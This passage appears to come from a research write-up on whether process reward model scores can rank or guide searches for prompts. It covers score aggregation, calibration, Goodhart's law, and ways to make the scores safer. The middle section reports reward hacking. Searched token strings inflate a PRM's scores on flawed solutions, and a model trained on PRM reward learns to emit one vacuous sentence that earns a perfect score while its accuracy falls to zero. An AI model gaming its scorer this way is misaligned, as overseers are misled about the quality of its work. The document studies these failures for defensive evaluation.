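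Taking the lowest score avoids that penalty only if the scores contain no noise. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, 18% of sound 10-step solutions and 55% of sound 40-step solutions will have at least one step wrongly scored low.

Averaging, which *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) uses for best-of-N, has the opposite fault. The serious error in the table lowers the average by only 0.02. Padding also raises the average. If a model adds ten restatements that score 0.99 each to ten steps that average 0.85, the average rises to 0.92.

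The discounted sum, a formula from the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), adds up the step scores but gives earlier steps less weight. Here it multiplies each score by 0.9 for every step that follows it. With this formula, the 40-step version with an error scores higher than the sound 10-step version.

Some PRMs estimate the chance of success after each step, and the last estimate alone can serve as the score for the whole trace. The number of steps then has no direct effect on the score, but the score is close to an outcome reward model's and may miss false steps that lead to a right answer.

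Using the product of the step scores instead of the lowest one barely affected Lightman and colleagues' best-of-N result, but their solutions all shared one layout, so the result is weak evidence about prompts that produce different layouts. A fairer comparison would split all traces into steps of similar size before scoring them, and check that the prompts rank the same under either rule.

### Calibration for each prompt

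A scorer is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the traces it scores at 0.8 are right. If this holds for each prompt separately, each prompt's average score equals its accuracy, so the scores rank the prompts correctly. Calibration over a mixture of prompts doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. With equal numbers of traces from prompts A and B, the scorer in the first table gets 0.10. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores from 0.121 to 0.157 for its probes on Qwen3 models and calls the probes reasonably calibrated. The scores are only roughly comparable because the questions differ, but a good Brier score doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of prompts.

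Calibration also depends on difficulty. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) plotted the product scores of a Qwen PRM for correct and incorrect traces. The scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on two harder datasets, where many correct traces scored low.

One remedy is to label some traces from each prompt and measure the scorer's average error on them. In the first example, the scores are 0.18 too high for A and 0.10 too low for B. Correcting for these errors gives the true accuracies, 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B.

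The correction needs labels, which removes part of the reason for using a proxy, but it needs fewer than a plain accuracy estimate does. If unlabelled traces are plentiful, A needs about half as many labelled traces for the same precision, and B about a quarter as many. This reduction matters little when a program can check answers, but it could matter a great deal for soundness, where an expert has to read each trace.

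### No direct test so far

A brief search found no study that chooses prompts by the average score of a PRM or a probe. Recent prompt optimisers still score prompts by task success. *PRL* (2025) trains one model to write prompts and rewards each prompt by how well a second, fixed model performs with it. The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses failed examples to rewrite a prompt for up to three rounds, then selects the version with the highest validation accuracy.

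The closest method is Prompt-OIRL, the predictor from Sun and colleagues, which learns a score for choosing prompts but doesn't use reasoning traces. A later test suggests that its choices don't transfer well to harder problems. When *TRPrompt* (2025) trained it on GSM8K, the chosen prompts gave 29.55% accuracy on GSMHard, a harder variant, and 22.14% on MATH. The paper's own method, also called TRPrompt, did better on MATH after the same training.

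*What Am I Missing?* uses a probe during reasoning to decide when the model should pause for a question-and-answer step. The saliency and hidden-state norm methods use internal measurements to choose a prompt for each question, but neither uses a probe trained to recognise correct traces.

The extra work of scoring traces may explain part of the gap. A PRM can't score a trace until the model has written it, and by then the final answer is available. With an answer key, scoring the trace as well only adds work, unless someone wants to know whether the reasoning is sound. A trace score is more useful when there is no key, but then it is hard to check that the score ranks prompts correctly.

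### Searching for a high score

Ranking a fixed set of prompts is easier than searching for new ones. A search keeps the highest-scoring prompt, and a high score can reflect either a good prompt or an error in the scoring.

Suppose the true quality of candidate prompts has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the scorer's bias for or against each prompt has a standard deviation of 4 points. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. On average, only 9/25, or 36%, of a winner's lead then reflects true quality.

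| Candidates tried | Winner's lead in score | Real lead in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 5.8 points |

More searching still finds better prompts in this model, but the scorer's error grows faster than the real gain. Scoring more traces would not help, because the error is a bias specific to the combination of scorer and prompt, not sampling noise.

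A real search can do worse than this because it also changes the kind of text the scorer receives. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the *proxy gap* as an output's true value minus its proxy score. They explain that strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where the scorer is least reliable and superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

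### What happens to PRMs under optimisation

The best evidence on PRMs as targets comes from model training, not prompt search. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) tested two families of PRM, Skywork and Qwen, under increasing pressure.

They first edited existing solutions. Rewording a solution, lengthening or shortening it, or reordering the text within a step changed the average score by at most 0.04. This is encouraging for comparing prompts that people wrote without the PRM in mind, but prompts often differ by only a few points of accuracy. If correct traces score 0.5 higher than wrong ones on average, a 2-point accuracy advantage raises a prompt's average score by only 0.01, so a style effect of 0.03 could reverse the ranking.

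Scores varied more in response to real errors. Inserting an unjustified assumption lowered the Qwen PRM's average score by 0.78, but the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the scores by just 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. Much of the score therefore depends on the solution's text, whether or not it answers the question. The paper's text and summary table give conflicting results on which PRM better detects a solution paired with the wrong question.

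The researchers also searched directly for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Strings found on one set of solutions raised the smaller Skywork PRM's average score on new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39, and the Qwen PRM's barely rose. Each set had only eight solutions, so these figures are rough.

In the last experiment, they trained a small Qwen language model on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no false step for an error-detecting PRM to penalize.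 The Qwen PRM failed in this way even though it had resisted the token strings.

The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 in training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved.

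The low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of the 30 AIME problems to begin with, and 4% is about one problem. Accuracy had little room to fall, and the problems may have been too hard for any reward to help.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang ran a clearer test, because their models could solve many of the problems. They trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, using either correct answers or the product of a PRM's step scores as the reward. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

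| Model size and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, final answers | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| 1.5B, PRM product | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| 7B, final answers | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| 7B, PRM product | 92.0% | 61.0% |

The PRM reward badly damaged the smaller model but made almost no difference to the larger one. Optimising a PRM score is therefore risky but does not always cause collapse.

Prompt search is probably safer than training, because it changes only the instruction and may try dozens or hundreds of candidates, whereas training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights. But a prompt can still change outputs drastically, as the reversed GEPA search showed. A search guided by a PRM could also select prompts that tell the model to avoid definite claims, because such prompts produce few detectable errors.

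### When process rewards give no useful signal

Some developers have abandoned process rewards. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on outcomes after step rewards failed. That was in early 2025, with the process reward models (PRMs) of the time, and other companies may have had better results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that OpenAI is believed to use PRMs to train its reasoning models, but the company has not published its method.

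*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, from November 2025, reports a second case, in which step rewards failed. The researchers also tried rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately in some runs and giving the reasoning a weighted mixture of both rewards in others, but no combination helped.

This is weak evidence against trained PRMs, because none of the step scores came from one. The paper also gives no figures for these attempts, and the tasks were hard to learn from any reward. On the algebra task, all three models learned from training on final answers alone to answer "Unknown" to every question, which was right half the time. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of the model's own attempts raised accuracy to between 61% and 99%.

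### Ways to make the score safer

The simplest fix is to add the step score to accuracy. With equal weights, prompt A from the first example gets 0.60 + 0.78 = 1.38 and prompt B gets 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50, so B, the better prompt, ranks first. But A would rank first again if the step score had more than 2.5 times the weight of accuracy.

VeriGate avoids choosing a weight. For each training question, the model makes several attempts. If some are right and some wrong, only the final answers determine the reward. If all are wrong, the final answers can't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so the method uses PRM step scores instead. Trained this way, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.1% on GSM8K and 41.6% on MATH-500, slightly more than with final answers alone. Without this restriction on the PRM, it reached 67.7% and 34.0%.

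A similar rule for prompts could compare final answers first and use step scores only on questions where the answers don't show which prompt is better, including those both prompts get right but with reasoning that may differ in soundness. Scoring errors could then do less harm, though this rule is untested.

VeriGate also compares each step score with the average over all attempts at the same question, so a bias that raises every score by the same amount cancels out. This protection would not carry over to comparing prompts, because the signal there is the difference between the prompts' average scores. Subtracting each prompt's own average would remove that signal along with the bias.

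#### Retraining the scorer

Another approach is to train a PRM that makes fewer mistakes. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues found in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (June 2026) that a widely used Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps on PRMBench but also 69.3% of wrong ones. They attribute its acceptance of wrong steps partly to its training data, in which most labelled steps are correct even in solutions that fail.

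Their method, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps after the same partial solution. If r⁺ is the score of the correct step and r⁻ that of the wrong one, training minimises

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

The loss falls as the correct step's score rises further above the wrong step's. The researchers created difficult wrong steps without new human labels by taking later steps from the same solution and presenting them too early. For example, a final root may be correct, but it doesn't follow from a half-solved equation. This increased the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000. After retraining, the PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps and 87.3% of correct ones.

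Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that accepting wrong solutions is worse than rejecting right ones. For a scorer that only accepts or rejects, they prove that best-of-N accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as N grows, where p is the share of solutions that are right and α the share of wrong solutions that the scorer accepts. This assumes that it accepts every right solution. If p is 0.3 and α is 0.2, best-of-N can't exceed 68%, however many solutions one samples. If the scorer instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some right ones, one needs more samples, but accuracy still approaches 100%.

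This asymmetry disappears when one compares averages, because rejecting correct steps shrinks the gap between prompts just as much as accepting wrong ones. If 90% of one prompt's steps are correct and 80% of another's are, the shares of steps that a PRM accepts will differ by 10 points multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong steps. That gives 2.6 points for the original PRM and 4.0 for the retrained one. Retraining helped because it lowered the acceptance rate for wrong steps more than the rate for correct ones.

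Comparing prompts requires scores that are comparable between contexts, but the pairwise loss does not directly make them so. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores in the same context, so adding a constant to both leaves it unchanged.

As a training reward, the retrained PRM raised the small Qwen model's GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5%. The starting figures for all six benchmarks match those for the PRM product reward in the VeriGate paper, which shares two authors, so the experiments were probably the same. If so, retraining closed a little over a quarter of the gap between 31.2% and the 71.1% that the model reached with final answers as the reward.

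#### Checking with another scorer

A second PRM can help detect when a search has exploited the first. Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained two models using the Qwen PRM, then scored their outputs with both that PRM and Math-Shepherd, which they had not used in training. The model trained on the PRM product averaged 0.51 with the Qwen PRM and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd, while the VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The two models' accuracy on these problems was almost the same, at under 2%, so the higher Qwen score did not reflect more right answers.

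Agreement between scorers is less reassuring, because they may share faults. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that language-model judges tended to disagree with people on the same cases, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would rank many prompts by a trace score and check the ranking against accuracy and against expert judgements of the reasoning. It could run as follows:

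1. Collect about 50 prompts with different wording, length and layout, including some that should fail, such as the poor parity template.
2. Run each prompt four times on the same 500 questions, none of which the scorer saw in training. This gives 100,000 traces.
3. Fix the rule for combining step scores in advance, using other prompts.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the prompts' average scores and their accuracies.
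5. Have experts judge the soundness of a sample of traces without knowing which prompt produced them or how they scored.

With 50 prompts, a rank correlation above roughly 0.28 would be statistically significant. The number of traces experts can read limits the last step. Sampling 100 traces from each of 20 prompts would give them 2,000 to read, and the margin of error on each prompt's share of sound traces would still be about 8 to 10 points. The most useful prompts to sample would have similar accuracy but very different trace scores, because that is where the trace score should add information beyond accuracy.

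A score for reasoning traces needs to be compared with simple features such as length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a hidden-state probe to choose among four answers to each question. On 39 questions that had both right and wrong answers among the four, the probe chose a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had hit the token limit, chose a right one 35 times. In a second set of 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times and the surface-feature selector 24 times, too small a difference to rule out luck.

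To remove the effect of length from the comparison of prompts, one can use the partial correlation

(r_sa − r_sl × r_al) / √((1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_al²)),

where r_sa is the correlation between score and accuracy, r_sl between score and length, and r_al between accuracy and length. If these are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.22. Both figures are worth reporting, because a longer trace may cause the higher accuracy by adding useful computation. The score should also compete with cheaper methods, including trace length alone, agreement between runs, and accuracy on 50 labelled questions. If one of these ranks the prompts equally well, there is little reason to run a PRM for that purpose.

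In the second half of the test, an optimiser such as GEPA would search for prompts that raise the score, with budgets of perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. At each budget, the researchers would measure the winning prompt's accuracy on new questions, the soundness of its reasoning as judged by experts, and its score from a second PRM. For comparison, they would run the same search with accuracy as the target.

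If the trace score, accuracy and soundness all keep rising, the score is a usable target up to the largest budget tested. If the score keeps rising after the other two level off, it may still be good for comparing prompts that people wrote, but a search should stop earlier or use a different target. Soundness could also improve while accuracy stays flat, which would be the best argument for trace scores, because a search based on final answers cannot identify prompts that improve only soundness.
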